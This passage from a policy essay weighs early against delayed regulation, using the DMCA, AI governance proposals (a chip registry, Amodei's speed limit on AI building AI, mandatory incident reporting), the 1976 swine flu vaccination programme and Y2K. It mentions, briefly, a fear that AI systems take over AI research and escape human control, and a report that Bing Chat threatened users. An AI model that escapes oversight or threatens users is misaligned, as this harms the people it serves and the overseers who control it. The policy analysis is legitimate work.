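That might not have been a good thing. Winter and Bullock judge a rule by how well it serves its own purpose, and by that standard the Act failed completely. But a customer who bought an iPod without paying a royalty might not regret that failure much. A rule that covers too little often stops mattering, and the harm is mostly that people think they have dealt with a problem when they haven't.

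Rules that cover too much can do more damage than rules that cover too little. In the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, Congress banned tools for breaking the encryption on copyrighted works. One of the law's architects said the drafters had aimed at "black boxes", physical devices like the ones people used to unscramble cable television. The boxes never came, and pirates shared free software instead. The wording was broad enough to cover this software, but it also covered more than anybody in Congress had intended. Courts held that it was illegal to distribute the programs, and even to link to websites that carried them, although earlier courts had treated computer code as a form of protected speech. Broad wording may therefore keep a rule applicable when the threat changes, but also make the rule harmful.

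### Why Winter and Bullock still want to start early

Winter and Bullock, who collected these failures, also want governments to spend almost without limit on preparing for AI. They reconcile the two by separating rules from capacity. Binding rules are hard to change and depend on a forecast, while hiring experts and setting up laboratories depend on one much less. Employing a few engineers who followed the computer industry closely would not have committed the Congress of 1992 to digital tape, and it might have helped Congress write a better law or decide to wait.

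Winter and Bullock apply the same reasoning to decisions not to regulate. In 2025 the US House and Senate considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban because Congress passes so few laws that it would probably have neither reversed the ban nor replaced it. Ball expects the politics of AI to get coarser and more populist. A reader who commented on Ball's essay argued that a government that waits may therefore understand the problem better by the time it acts but be less able to pass a sensible law.

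The separation isn't complete, though. A duty to report needs a definition of who must report, and that definition will contain a proxy. The staff of a new agency will also have jobs to protect and a view of the danger that they formed when they were hired, whether or not any statute contains it. A test laboratory can switch to a new danger more easily than a royalty scheme can, so Winter and Bullock's approach probably reduces lock-in a good deal, but it doesn't remove it.

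### When a general agency is too slow

Suppose the danger is both fast and irreversible. A government with excellent information might discover it in March but not get the legal power to act until the following year. People who expect this kind of threat would rather have the power ready, even if their picture of the danger is partly wrong.

The legal scholar Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, defends this view with a "maximin" rule, under which a government picks the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Tokson argues that if regulation reduces a real risk of catastrophe, governments need not measure the risk exactly before acting. But the rule favours powers aimed at one threat only if they can't make anything else worse. In the ministry example it favours general capacity, because the threat-specific body makes a different threat worse. Winter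 and Bullock similarly doubt arguments from catastrophe, because powerful AI might also prevent one, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, so restrictions have worst cases too.

The AI Futures Project, a group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has a more concrete picture of what to prepare for. It fears that AI systems will take over AI research and improve so quickly that people lose control. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Marsh that most of the group's staff tentatively agree with, describes four ways this could go. In the best, the US and China agree to slow down and can check each other's compliance. In the next, the US government builds a lead over China and spends it on safety research. In the other two, the race is left to the companies, and the leading company is either somewhat worried about safety or not worried at all. Marsh thinks the deal would be by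 far the safest of the four, but also the least likely.

Marsh therefore wants the US to prepare for a deal now. One proposal is a registry of advanced AI chips that records where they are and who owns them. Another is equipment that would let a data centre keep running approved models but prevent it from training new ones. The government would pay for the research, test the equipment in small data centres and train a few thousand inspectors and installers to fit it if a deal came.

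One argument for starting early is that every year there are more chips to find, and China makes more of its own. AI companies will also be more powerful by the time anyone needs a deal, and they will fight any plan to unplug chips because it would cost them most of their revenue. They might accept a plan that lets them keep serving customers, but only if it already works. A general agency with good staff but no particular plan would have to invent one in the middle of a crisis.

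Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, replies that nobody knows enough about superintelligent systems to write policy for them. Much of the work aimed at them is "bound to miss the point", and Leicht thinks the specific proposals so far have mostly turned out not to apply. Leicht would rather protect governments' ability to make good decisions, for instance by preparing for job losses and ensuring that poorer countries have access to advanced AI, so that they have less reason to feel threatened. But Leicht assumes a gap, probably of years, between human-level AI and superintelligence, and says the argument does not apply for people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion. Marsh's preparations are for people who think the gap may be short. A government can learn from the first disruptions and then act if the gap lasts five years, but it can't build a chip registry in five months.

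Marsh's own list of doubtful measures gives the critics some support, since it includes several that are popular with people who share Marsh's fears. Better security at AI companies would stop foreign spies from stealing models, but it might also hide a dangerous jump in progress from everyone outside. Export controls on chips would slow China down, but they also encourage smuggling and push China to build its own supply, which would make a later deal harder to check. Marsh can't say whether these measures would be good or bad, even if the threat is exactly the one expected. Marsh also concedes that adding AI experts to the government could do net harm if they helped pass bad regulation or helped a president take control of the industry, but considers this a minor worry.

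More recent work from the same group is just as tentative. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest ways for the US to control when AI above a given level of ability gets built. They answer the usual worry about China by pointing out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal from. They acknowledge that they spent "the better part of a week" on the proposals, which is not much time for rules that could be in force for decades.

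### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has moved towards supporting specific powers during 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Quartz (2026) reported that he had concluded it was time to go "beyond transparency" to binding rules, with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue.

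In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government could block a release, or even the training of a model.
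- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
- Further legislation would moderate how fast the whole industry advanced.

Much of this is information-gathering that Winter and Bullock would welcome, but the power to block models and the two limits on speed go well beyond that. Amodei argues for them because voluntary restraint fails if a single company defects, and a well-informed agency without the power to block models couldn't stop that company either.

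The speed limit is the part most closely fitted to one threat. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, puts the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. If a company needs *T* days to build a new model with the help of the last one, and must first wait *W* days, it can produce at most about 365 ÷ (*T* + *W*) generations a year.

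| Days to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 |

The building times are invented, and the formula overstates the delay because older models could keep working in the meantime. Still, the pattern supports Amodei's position. A 90-day wait removes about a third of the generations when people set the pace and each model takes half a year, but nine-tenths when AI has cut that time to ten days. So the rule has the most effect where the feared threat is real, as a low-regret measure should, although losing a third of progress would not be a small loss to a patient waiting for a new drug.

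But the rule also relies on a proxy. The wait would begin when a company trained a model with "significantly greater capabilities". A company might never trigger it if it trained a long series of slightly better models, or if it kept the same model and improved the software through which thousands of copies work together. Self-improvement could then legally continue at full speed, much as the Rio stayed within the law because its music passed through a hard drive.

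A legislature can create a power to block models for one threat, but it can't be sure that later officials will use it only for that. Winter and Bullock observe that some of what the US government did or threatened in its dispute with Anthropic, such as forcing a company to modify a model, is what one might want it to be able to do quickly in a real emergency. Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. That would help, but every procedural step takes time, and the argument for these powers was that the threat might leave very little time to act.

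Other critics find the outline too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei simply asserts that careful companies can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards deal with most of the problems of today's systems but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. If that is right, Amodei's law could itself entrench a wrong assumption, because companies that had passed every test and completed every waiting period would have a good argument that the government should leave them alone.

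### Whether to wait for evidence

Ball and Leicht both want to know more before governments commit themselves, but Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the evidence will not arrive on its own, and that what does arrive will be biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Many of the researchers who might study such failures have taken money from the industry. Past evidence is also a poor guide to a disaster without precedent. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth.

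Companies even have a reason not to create the evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses against putting safety concerns in writing, because an opposing lawyer may later use the documents in court. If nobody requires a company to record a danger, its safest course may be not to write it down. A government that waits for proof could therefore wait a very long time, as tobacco companies knew when they spent years calling for more research.

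But their argument supports hurrying only one kind of regulation. Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do, from "process" regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry process rules, which produce the missing knowledge. Their 15 proposals, such as registering models, reporting incidents and documenting how to shut a system down, do not depend on any particular view of the danger. By this reasoning, a government should adopt Amodei's risk assessments now, but the speed limit would need a separate defence.

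Some of the people they criticise may not disagree. Bommasani and 16 co-authors, whose call for evidence-based policy is one of their main targets, ask for a high standard of evidence when a policy is "highly committal", and a requirement to file a report probably isn't. The real dispute is about what reporting rules lead to. Casper and colleagues say that if they lead to stricter rules, it will be because the reports persuaded policymakers. Someone who takes Pierson seriously would doubt that persuasion is the only cause, because an office that collects reports will also have a budget to defend and companies that have grown used to it.

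### Four questions of fact

Much of this disagreement comes down to four questions that evidence could help to answer.

**What harm does a false alarm do?** Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" when rival companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A wait that applied to every American company would hurt each of them less, since none would fall behind the others. But useful products would still reach the public later, and Chinese companies would not have to wait. Ball suggests a possible greater harm, the loss of open models that might have kept powerful companies in check. That loss would be hard to measure even afterwards.

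Work done against one threat varies in how well it carries over to another. Marsh's chip registry would be useful against any danger that needs large data centres and almost useless against one that runs on a laptop. The skills of people who test models seem likely to transfer better, while a law about digital tape transferred hardly at all. Supporters of general capacity need most of what they propose to carry over, whereas supporters of specific powers can accept that theirs won't if they are confident enough about the threat.

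**Can the government loosen or redirect the oversight?** Marsh would limit a proposed congressional committee on advanced AI to two years, so it would end on its own. The computer export controls show that officials can update a number many times and still keep the wrong measure. If governments usually revise the institutions they build, an early mistake does little harm, and Ball's caution does more harm than good.

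When a different threat arrives, an institution built for the old one may help, or it may be irrelevant, in which case the government has lost only money. It may also make things worse, by applying the old rule to people it was never meant for or by keeping scarce experts on the old problem. Marsh and Amodei say little about this, perhaps because they think they know what is coming. Ball's "big concern" is that early regulation will lock in a bad arrangement, but Ball's evidence is mostly about rules, and a public health service or a laboratory may behave quite differently from a statute.

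## When the threat never comes: the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme

In January 1976 respiratory illness spread through Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. One recruit refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks epidemics, identified the virus in him and three others as swine flu. Scientists believed a virus of this kind had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Hardly anyone under 50 was likely to have antibodies against swine flu.

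By the middle of December 1976, the US government had vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. This is a real example of the "no threat" column in the regret table. Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977, asked two Harvard scholars to find out what had happened. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed the decisions from official files and interviews with many of the people who made them.

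### The March decision

Blood tests suggested that the virus had spread widely from person to person. David Sencer, who directed the CDC at the time, and Donald Millar, who ran the vaccination programme there, write in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that more than 200 recruits were infected. Neustadt and Fineberg report an estimate as high as 500. But only about 13 had become ill. The army checked its other camps, state officials searched the rest of New Jersey and the World Health Organization (WHO) asked abroad, but by early March none had found another outbreak.

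Flu specialists were already expecting a pandemic. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the most respected, had just written in the New York Times that pandemics came every 11 years, citing those of 1946, 1957 and 1968. According to another theory, old strains returned once enough people had been born who had never been exposed to them, and swine flu seemed a likely candidate.

Sencer called together his outside vaccine advisers on 10 March. The timing mattered because manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs. They had just finished the next winter's ordinary vaccine, and if they slaughtered their roosters as usual, they could not start again for several months. The advisers agreed that the companies should make a swine flu vaccine and that the government should plan how to give it. Most of them put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but they kept these figures to themselves.

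Russell Alexander, of the University of Washington's public health school, thought doctors should be slow to put foreign material into 200 million bodies. He asked at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and store the vaccine instead. According to a New York Times reporter who was there, nobody answered. Alexander spoke so mildly that some other advisers later only vaguely remembered him mentioning stockpiling.

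Three days later Sencer finished a nine-page memo to his superiors. He recommended that the government buy vaccine for the whole population and try to vaccinate 213 million people in three months. He wrote that it was a "go or no go" decision and that the egg supply left about two weeks to make it.

The warnings grew stronger as they moved up through the government. Sencer had written of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. After meeting him on 15 March, David Mathews, the health secretary, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Yet an adviser who gave the virus a 2 percent chance of spreading, and a 2 percent chance of then being as deadly as in 1918, would have put the chance of both at 1 in 2,500.

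On 24 March President Gerald Ford met a group of experts in the Cabinet Room. He asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He asked for objections, heard none, and offered to see anyone with doubts in private. Alexander was not invited. Ford then went straight to the press room with Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the two polio vaccines, and announced a programme for "every man, woman, and child in the United States". Congress gave him the $135 million he asked for, and he signed the appropriation on 15 April.

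Many of the programme's supporters had their own reasons to like it. Kilbourne wanted to show the country the value of preventive medicine, and one adviser saw a chance to win recognition for epidemiology, which he thought got too little credit. Theodore Cooper, the government's top health official, hoped to involve parents and voluntary groups in vaccination permanently. Neustadt and Fineberg found no sign that Ford was seeking votes. His aides had told him he could not win politically whether or not the pandemic came.

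### From April to December

The plan assumed one dose per person. Trials in the spring showed that a single dose either worked poorly in children or gave many of them sore arms and fevers, so the programme could not yet include them. By then Sabin had changed his mind. At a meeting in June he argued for storing the vaccine and training local volunteers to inoculate their neighbourhoods if the virus came back. State officials replied that their plans were too far along to change, and most of the advisers voted to carry on.

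Days later the insurance industry announced that it would not cover the manufacturers. In *Reyes v. Wyeth*, a court had upheld an award of $200,000 to a baby who caught polio after vaccination, because the company had not adequately warned the family of the risk. The vaccine companies feared more such awards, while the insurers worried more about the cost of answering claims, including baseless ones, from up to 200 million people. The companies demanded that the government cover their legal losses and refused to bottle the vaccine until someone did. Sencer and Millar believe this persuaded the public that something was wrong with the vaccine.

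Congress was in no hurry to help drug companies, since nobody had found another outbreak. In early August, men who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia began dying of an unknown respiratory disease. Swine flu seemed a possible cause for a few days, until laboratory tests ruled it out. By then the alarm had already sped up the legislation, and Ford signed it on 12 August. Anyone harmed by the vaccine would now claim against the federal government, which could try to recover the money from a negligent company.

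Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later three people over 70 died soon after their injections at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended their programmes. Millar explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die on any given day, so some were bound to die just after a flu shot. He was right, and the states soon resumed. CDC officials had foreseen such deaths but decided not to warn the public beforehand because a warning might discourage people from getting vaccinated.

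In November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome after vaccination. In this disorder the immune system damages the nerves, causing weakness or paralysis. Most patients recover within nine months, but 3 to 5 percent die. When the state's immunisation officer first rang the CDC, the doctor who answered was not interested in just one case. More reports followed from Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey, and the CDC surveyed neurologists in 11 states. On 16 December Cooper suspended the programme, because officials thought they could not keep asking people to consent to a risk they were unable to describe.

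### How dangerous the vaccine was

The best estimate is about one extra case of Guillain-Barré for every 100,000 people vaccinated. It originally comes from the CDC's national count, *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (Schonberger et al., 1979), which found 1,098 cases that began between October and January, 532 of them in people who had recently been vaccinated. *Influenza Vaccines and Neurological Complications*, the Institute of Medicine's review of this and later studies, puts the excess at 8.8 cases per million within six weeks of vaccination, or about 400 among the 45 million civilians vaccinated.

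During the lawsuits that followed, critics questioned how the CDC had calculated the risk and objected that its analysis gave too little detail about its data. Langmuir and colleagues reanalysed the data under a court order. They counted only adults with extensive weakness and attributed 211 to 246 cases to the vaccine, or about 5 per million. Safranek and colleagues then reviewed the medical records in Michigan and Minnesota and asked neurologists to confirm each diagnosis without knowing who had been vaccinated. They found 8.6 extra cases per million in one state and 9.7 in the other, close to the CDC's original figure.

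Studies of soldiers did not find an increase in Guillain-Barré syndrome, even though the army gave them double doses of the vaccine. The Institute of Medicine gave these studies less weight because soldiers are younger and healthier than most people, and because nobody had checked some of the figures. It concluded that the evidence favoured a causal link between the vaccine and the syndrome in adults. Thirty-two of the vaccinated patients with the syndrome died, although some of them would have developed it anyway.

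By comparison, the CDC's *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines* puts the risk from seasonal flu vaccine at one or two extra cases per million doses, in years with any increase. Nobody knows exactly why the 1976 vaccine carried a higher risk.

### Making the vaccine and injecting it

In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their study, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer should have separated the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to inject it. Making it was urgent because of the eggs needed to grow it, but the government could have watched for a second outbreak before deciding on injections, since the first doses would not be ready until summer. Fineberg later told WNYC Studios that the vaccine was a kind of insurance, and that officials never separated buying it from using it.

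Storing the vaccine instead of giving it to people would have saved at most about a quarter of the budget, because $100 million of the $134 million estimated in Sencer's memo was for the vaccine itself. But it would have avoided nearly all the cases of Guillain-Barré.

However, the case against waiting was serious. The body needs about two weeks to develop immunity after a flu shot. CDC staff estimated that a vaccination campaign would take two or three months, while air travellers could spread a pandemic strain across the country in less than two. If they were right, a government that waited for the second outbreak would vaccinate many people too late.

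Their estimate relied on the doubtful assumptions that clinics would have to recruit and train many new workers during the emergency, and would close on Sundays. Some sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have vaccinated everyone within about two months once the danger was real, because volunteers turn up in an emergency. Nobody tested either view. The actual campaign reached 80 percent of adults in some small states and no more than 10 percent in other places, which suggests a fast response would have been very uneven.

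Other countries did less. Britain bought a small stockpile and planned to vaccinate only people at high risk, while Canada's advisers recommended vaccinating about half the population. The WHO favoured waiting to see what happened. Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, found that the WHO gave this advice because its member countries had limited ability to produce vaccine, so it did not necessarily reflect better judgement.

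*Reflections* generalises Alexander's remark by asking what evidence, about which things, would make the government change course, when, and what it would do instead. One possible answer was a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Sencer could have asked for the vaccine and the clinics in March but made the injections depend on that trigger. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, later recommended a similar approach, with fixed review points.

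Without a trigger, officials had no particular reason to stop. In July Ford asked Cooper whether anything had changed since March. Cooper said that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Both statements were true, but most specialists by then thought the odds were falling week by week. Because Cooper had called the probability unknown both times, his answers could not show Ford that decline. Ford would have had a change to consider if Cooper had given him numbers, such as 10 percent in March and 3 percent in July.

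Sencer and Cooper were proud of having refused to give numbers. They and many of their colleagues thought it unprofessional to put a figure on something they could not measure, especially in front of laymen who might take it too literally. Their worry was reasonable, but Mathews heard "unknown", took it to mean greater than zero, and decided that this was enough to justify acting. Laymen still drew conclusions, but because of the refusal they did so without knowing that the advisers thought a pandemic was unlikely.

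Smaller commitments also made the plan harder to change. The CDC had printed 60 million consent forms before Congress required it to consult a national ethics commission about them. The commission made some sensible criticisms, but the CDC ignored several and addressed others by stapling an extra page to the old form. Ford's public promise was harder to withdraw than the forms. Sencer and Millar agree that a programme is harder to change or stop once it belongs to the president.

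### The matrix with an empty cell

Reuel Stallones, a Texas public health dean and one of the advisers in March, later used a four-cell matrix to explain their reasoning to Neustadt and Fineberg.

| | Pandemic | No pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Programme | Health protected | No harm to health |
| No programme | Avoidable illness and death | No harm to health |

On this view, the programme can never turn out worse than doing nothing, and it turns out much better if a pandemic comes. The probability of a pandemic therefore makes no difference as long as it is above zero. This may partly explain why nobody at the meeting argued about the numbers. Stallones summed up by saying that anyone who believed in preventive medicine had no choice.

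The mistake was in the top right cell, a programme without a pandemic. That outcome cost $135 million and left several hundred people with Guillain-Barré. It also took health workers away from other diseases. The Massachusetts health commissioner had objected for this reason, and some state officials worried about their measles and polio work. Any loss of public confidence in vaccines would belong in the cell too. The matrix also left out a third choice, which was to make the vaccine and store it.

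Once that cell includes some harm, the probability of a pandemic matters. The rough calculation here uses the risk of Guillain-Barré, which nobody could have known in March. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of dying from it at about 1 in 2 million, so vaccinating 200 million people would have killed about 100. The fairly mild pandemic of 1968 killed 34,000 Americans. Suppose the vaccine would have prevented half that many deaths, or 17,000, in a new pandemic. Universal vaccination then saves lives on average, compared with doing nothing, if the chance of a pandemic is above 100 ÷ 17,000, or about 0.6 percent. All the advisers' private estimates were higher.

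The choice between vaccinating everyone at once and storing the vaccine is closer. Suppose that waiting for a second outbreak would still have saved 80 percent of the 17,000. Vaccinating everyone at once would then save 3,400 more people if the pandemic came, and kill 100 without preventing any deaths if it didn't. If *p* is the probability of a pandemic, vaccinating at once is better when 3,400*p* is greater than 100(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 2.9 percent. If waiting would have saved only half of the 17,000, the threshold falls to about 1.2 percent.

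These thresholds are at or near the bottom of the range the advisers had in mind. Judged on deaths alone, the March plan was easier to defend than its reputation suggests, at least for anyone who thought the chance was 10 or 20 percent. But this calculation leaves out people the vaccine paralysed but did not kill, and by the autumn the probability had fallen. The plan could therefore have been reasonable in March and become a mistake by October without anyone making an error in between.

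### The Delphi study

Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) did quantify the problem, using the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates anonymously and can revise them after seeing the others' answers. Some of Sencer's advisers took part, though they saw it as a favour to a colleague and disliked having to put numbers on their judgements. The study appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 30 September, the day before vaccination began.

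Schoenbaum and colleagues used a 10 percent chance of an epidemic in their calculations. They estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if the government did nothing to prevent it, so the expected loss was about $600 million, more than four times the appropriation. The vaccine would have prevented only part of that loss. They assumed that, for each person in the target group, the vaccine would cost 50 cents to buy and another 50 cents to administer.

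They found that offering the vaccine to everyone would not give the largest net benefit. A programme for adults aged 25 and over was economically justified only if more than 59 percent of them accepted. There was a threshold because the costs depended on how many people the government planned for, while the benefits depended on how many were vaccinated.

A Gallup poll published at the end of August found that only 53 percent of Americans intended to have the shot. The government eventually ordered 146 million doses, enough for everyone over 18, but vaccinated only about 45 million people, less than a third of that number. The programme stopped early, but it had never looked likely to reach 59 percent, and weekly vaccinations had fallen from 6.4 million in mid-November to 2.3 million a month later. By this standard, the programme probably wasn't worth its cost even if the chance of an epidemic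 was as high as 10 percent.

The result depends on the experts' guesses and counts only economic costs. Sencer and Millar call the study the most serious attempt to poll scientists on whether to continue, but they point out that researchers now consider young children important spreaders of flu. If so, leaving them out would have reduced the benefit to everyone else. Cooper had told Congress that he wanted to reach at least 95 percent of the population, a target that some CDC specialists never took seriously.

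### Sencer and Millar's defence

Sencer and Millar wrote their account when governments were preparing for bird flu. They acknowledge that the decision to begin vaccinating is "worthy of serious question and debate", but they think it was right. For the first time, scientists had found a new strain early enough to make a vaccine before the flu season. If the virus had spread, the benefit of the vaccine would have far outweighed the small risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. The direct cost was less than $500 million in 2006 dollars, and a severe pandemic would have cost far more. They argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake.

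Sencer and Millar's best evidence is the surveillance. Laboratories identified a new strain within weeks. The CDC then set up a centre to watch for harm from the vaccine, with its own computer and staff around the clock. The centre helped detect a side effect that affects about one person in 100,000, which is too rare for an ordinary clinical trial to find. Sencer and Millar call the centre the programme's "Trojan horse" because its findings ended the programme. It is unusual for an agency to build a system that can prove it wrong, and to stop when that happens. The campaign also vaccinated twice as many people as any earlier flu programme.

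They have an obvious interest in the verdict, and one of their recollections conflicts with the documents. They say the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic, but Sencer's memo, which Neustadt and Fineberg reprint, mentions the pandemic and its death toll in the second item on its list of facts.

The preference for overreaction is sensible when the only alternative is to do too little. It doesn't settle whether to inject the vaccine in October or store it, because both were large and expensive responses. Sencer and Millar's argument is stronger for the decision to manufacture the vaccine, which had to come early and harmed no one's health, than for the injections, which did some harm and which the government could have reconsidered every month.

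### What outlasted the programme

Officials had foreseen the legal problem of vaccine injuries. In January 1976, before anyone had heard of swine flu at Fort Dix, the CDC proposed that the government take responsibility for injuries from the vaccines it promoted. Opponents in the health department feared this would set a precedent for other programmes, and the draft came back with a note reading "This is not a problem." A law like that would have helped any large vaccination campaign. Because none existed, Congress had to write one for a single vaccine in less than two weeks.

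The August law covered only swine flu, but it required the department to study permanent alternatives. The resulting report, in November 1977, was the department's first thorough analysis of the subject and pointed towards compensating victims without a court case. Califano sent it to Congress without a recommendation. The 1976 programme had made the problem visible, but Congress did not create a general compensation scheme until 1986, after a wave of lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine.

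CDC staff also drew a lesson about general capacity. In late 1977 they proposed that the government pay for flu vaccination every year for people at high risk, so that clinics would have a working system to expand in a pandemic. Neustadt and Fineberg were sceptical, because nobody had examined how well the states had performed in 1976, and a system that can deliver 50 million doses may not be able to deliver 200 million. The proposal also suited the CDC, which would have had a new grant to distribute.

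Safety monitoring carried over more clearly. In 2009 a new H1N1 flu virus, with a surface protein closely related to that of the 1976 virus, did cause a pandemic. According to *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines*, the experience of 1976 prompted closer monitoring during the 2009 campaign. Researchers in seven European countries followed a common protocol and found that Guillain-Barré was about 1.9 times as frequent as usual in the six weeks after vaccination. In the United States, TIME's *Study Finds Small Risk Of Guillain-Barre Syndrome From H1N1 Vaccine* reported 1.6 extra cases per million people vaccinated, less than a fifth of the 1976 rate. This time health officials could give the public figures while they continued to vaccinate.

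The vaccine might have had some unplanned value. *Cross-Neutralizing Antibodies to Pandemic 2009 H1N1 and Recent Seasonal H1N1 Influenza A* reports tests on stored blood from the 1976 vaccine trials. Samples from 77 percent of the subjects could neutralise a laboratory stand-in for the 2009 virus, compared with 85 percent for the 1976 strain. The vaccine therefore produced antibodies that worked against both, but the blood was drawn in 1976, so it cannot show whether the antibodies lasted 33 years. Scientists also have not established what level in this test protects a person from illness. Some older Americans may have had a little protection in 2009, but nobody could have counted on that when deciding in 1976.

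### Whether the public lost trust

People often cite the programme as a warning about false alarms. According to the summary published with *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), an interview with Fineberg in the WHO's journal, no pandemic came and "public health credibility suffered". The loss of credibility is plausible, but good measurements of it are hard to find.

There is some evidence of a short-term effect. After the Pittsburgh deaths, polls showed that the number of people who intended to have the shot gradually fell. Even so, the number vaccinated rose from 2.4 million in the week of the deaths to 6.4 million in the second week of November, as more clinics opened. Throughout the autumn, vaccination was less common in poor city neighbourhoods than in the suburbs, but that could reflect existing distrust.

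In 1978, Neustadt and Fineberg thought the programme's long-term effect on the general public was probably small and might even prove positive, since millions of people had heard of flu shots for the first time. They added that "nobody has good information" on this. Later accounts have done little to fill the gap. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a review of why people refuse vaccines, covers the episode and gives the Guillain-Barré figures, which show that the vaccine did some harm but not how many people trusted vaccines less as a result. A proper test would compare attitudes before and after 1976 and separate the programme's effect from the effects of Watergate and Vietnam, which had already damaged Americans' trust in their government.

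Flu vaccination did not collapse permanently after 1976. According to the Institute of Medicine, 67 percent of Americans aged 65 or over were getting the vaccine by 2001. The rate might have been higher without the 1976 programme, but it is hard to reconcile with a large and permanent loss of confidence. Some memory of the programme did survive. Relias Media's *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response* describes how US officials published an account of it in 2009 to reassure people about the new vaccine. This shows that officials expected the public to be worried, but a survey showing that people were worried would be stronger evidence.

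The damage is much better documented among officials and close observers. Within a year, journalists, doctors and members of Congress were calling the programme a fiasco. At the end of January 1977, Califano's department decided to replace Sencer as head of the CDC. The news came out on 7 February, during a public meeting about whether to release some of the remaining vaccine, and many onlookers wrongly assumed that Califano had dismissed him on the spot. For the following winter, the government went back to recommending ordinary flu vaccine for people at high risk and left the rest to private companies. More than a year after the suspension, some officials and scientists who had run the programme still became upset when they talked about it.

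## When the work may serve another purpose: fixing the year 2000 computer bug

By the end of 1976 it was clear that swine flu had not spread. The threat from the year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K, is harder to judge. Governments and companies spent years and hundreds of billions of dollars preparing for computers to fail on 1 January 2000, and almost nothing important failed. The day would have looked much the same whether the repairs had worked or there had never been much to repair. Defenders of the spending also argue that the resulting plans and backup systems helped New York recover from the attacks of 11 September 2001.

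### Two digits for the year

When computer memory was expensive, programmers saved space by storing only the last two digits of a year. Such a program reads 00 as 1900, so in 2000 it might calculate that someone born in 1960 was minus 60 years old. The fault could also appear long before 2000. The National Academies' *Background*, a chapter in a study of how the US Air Force handled Y2K, gives the example of engineers in Uruguay who ran into it in the late 1960s. They wanted to predict a river's flow from records that began in 1890, but their database had room for only two digits of each year, so they made up a code in which 01 stood for 1890.

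Many of the programs at risk in the 1990s handled payrolls and accounts on old mainframe computers, and programmers could rewrite them. But people also began to worry about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, power stations and cars. It was hard to tell which chips relied on a date, and faulty ones had to be replaced. Most predictions of general collapse depended on these chips.

### The response in Washington

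The US government was slow to start. In February 1997 the General Accounting Office (GAO) added Y2K to its list of high-risk problems, and a year later Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, under John Koskinen, to coordinate the repairs. The Council worked with industry through more than 25 working groups, because there was no time to write regulations for every kind of company. According to the GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), congressional committees held more than 100 hearings in four years. A House subcommittee graded each agency on a report card, and in April 1998 the Senate set up a special committee to study the problem and keep up the pressure.

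The GAO also published guides for agencies to follow. An agency first listed all its computer systems and picked out those its main work depended on. It then repaired or replaced them, tested them with future dates, and wrote a plan for carrying on by other means if they failed anyway. The listing alone was a large job because, according to Koskinen, no federal agency had a complete inventory of its computers beforehand. The share of the major agencies' most important systems that were ready for 2000 rose from 21 percent in May 1997 to 99.9 percent by December 1999.

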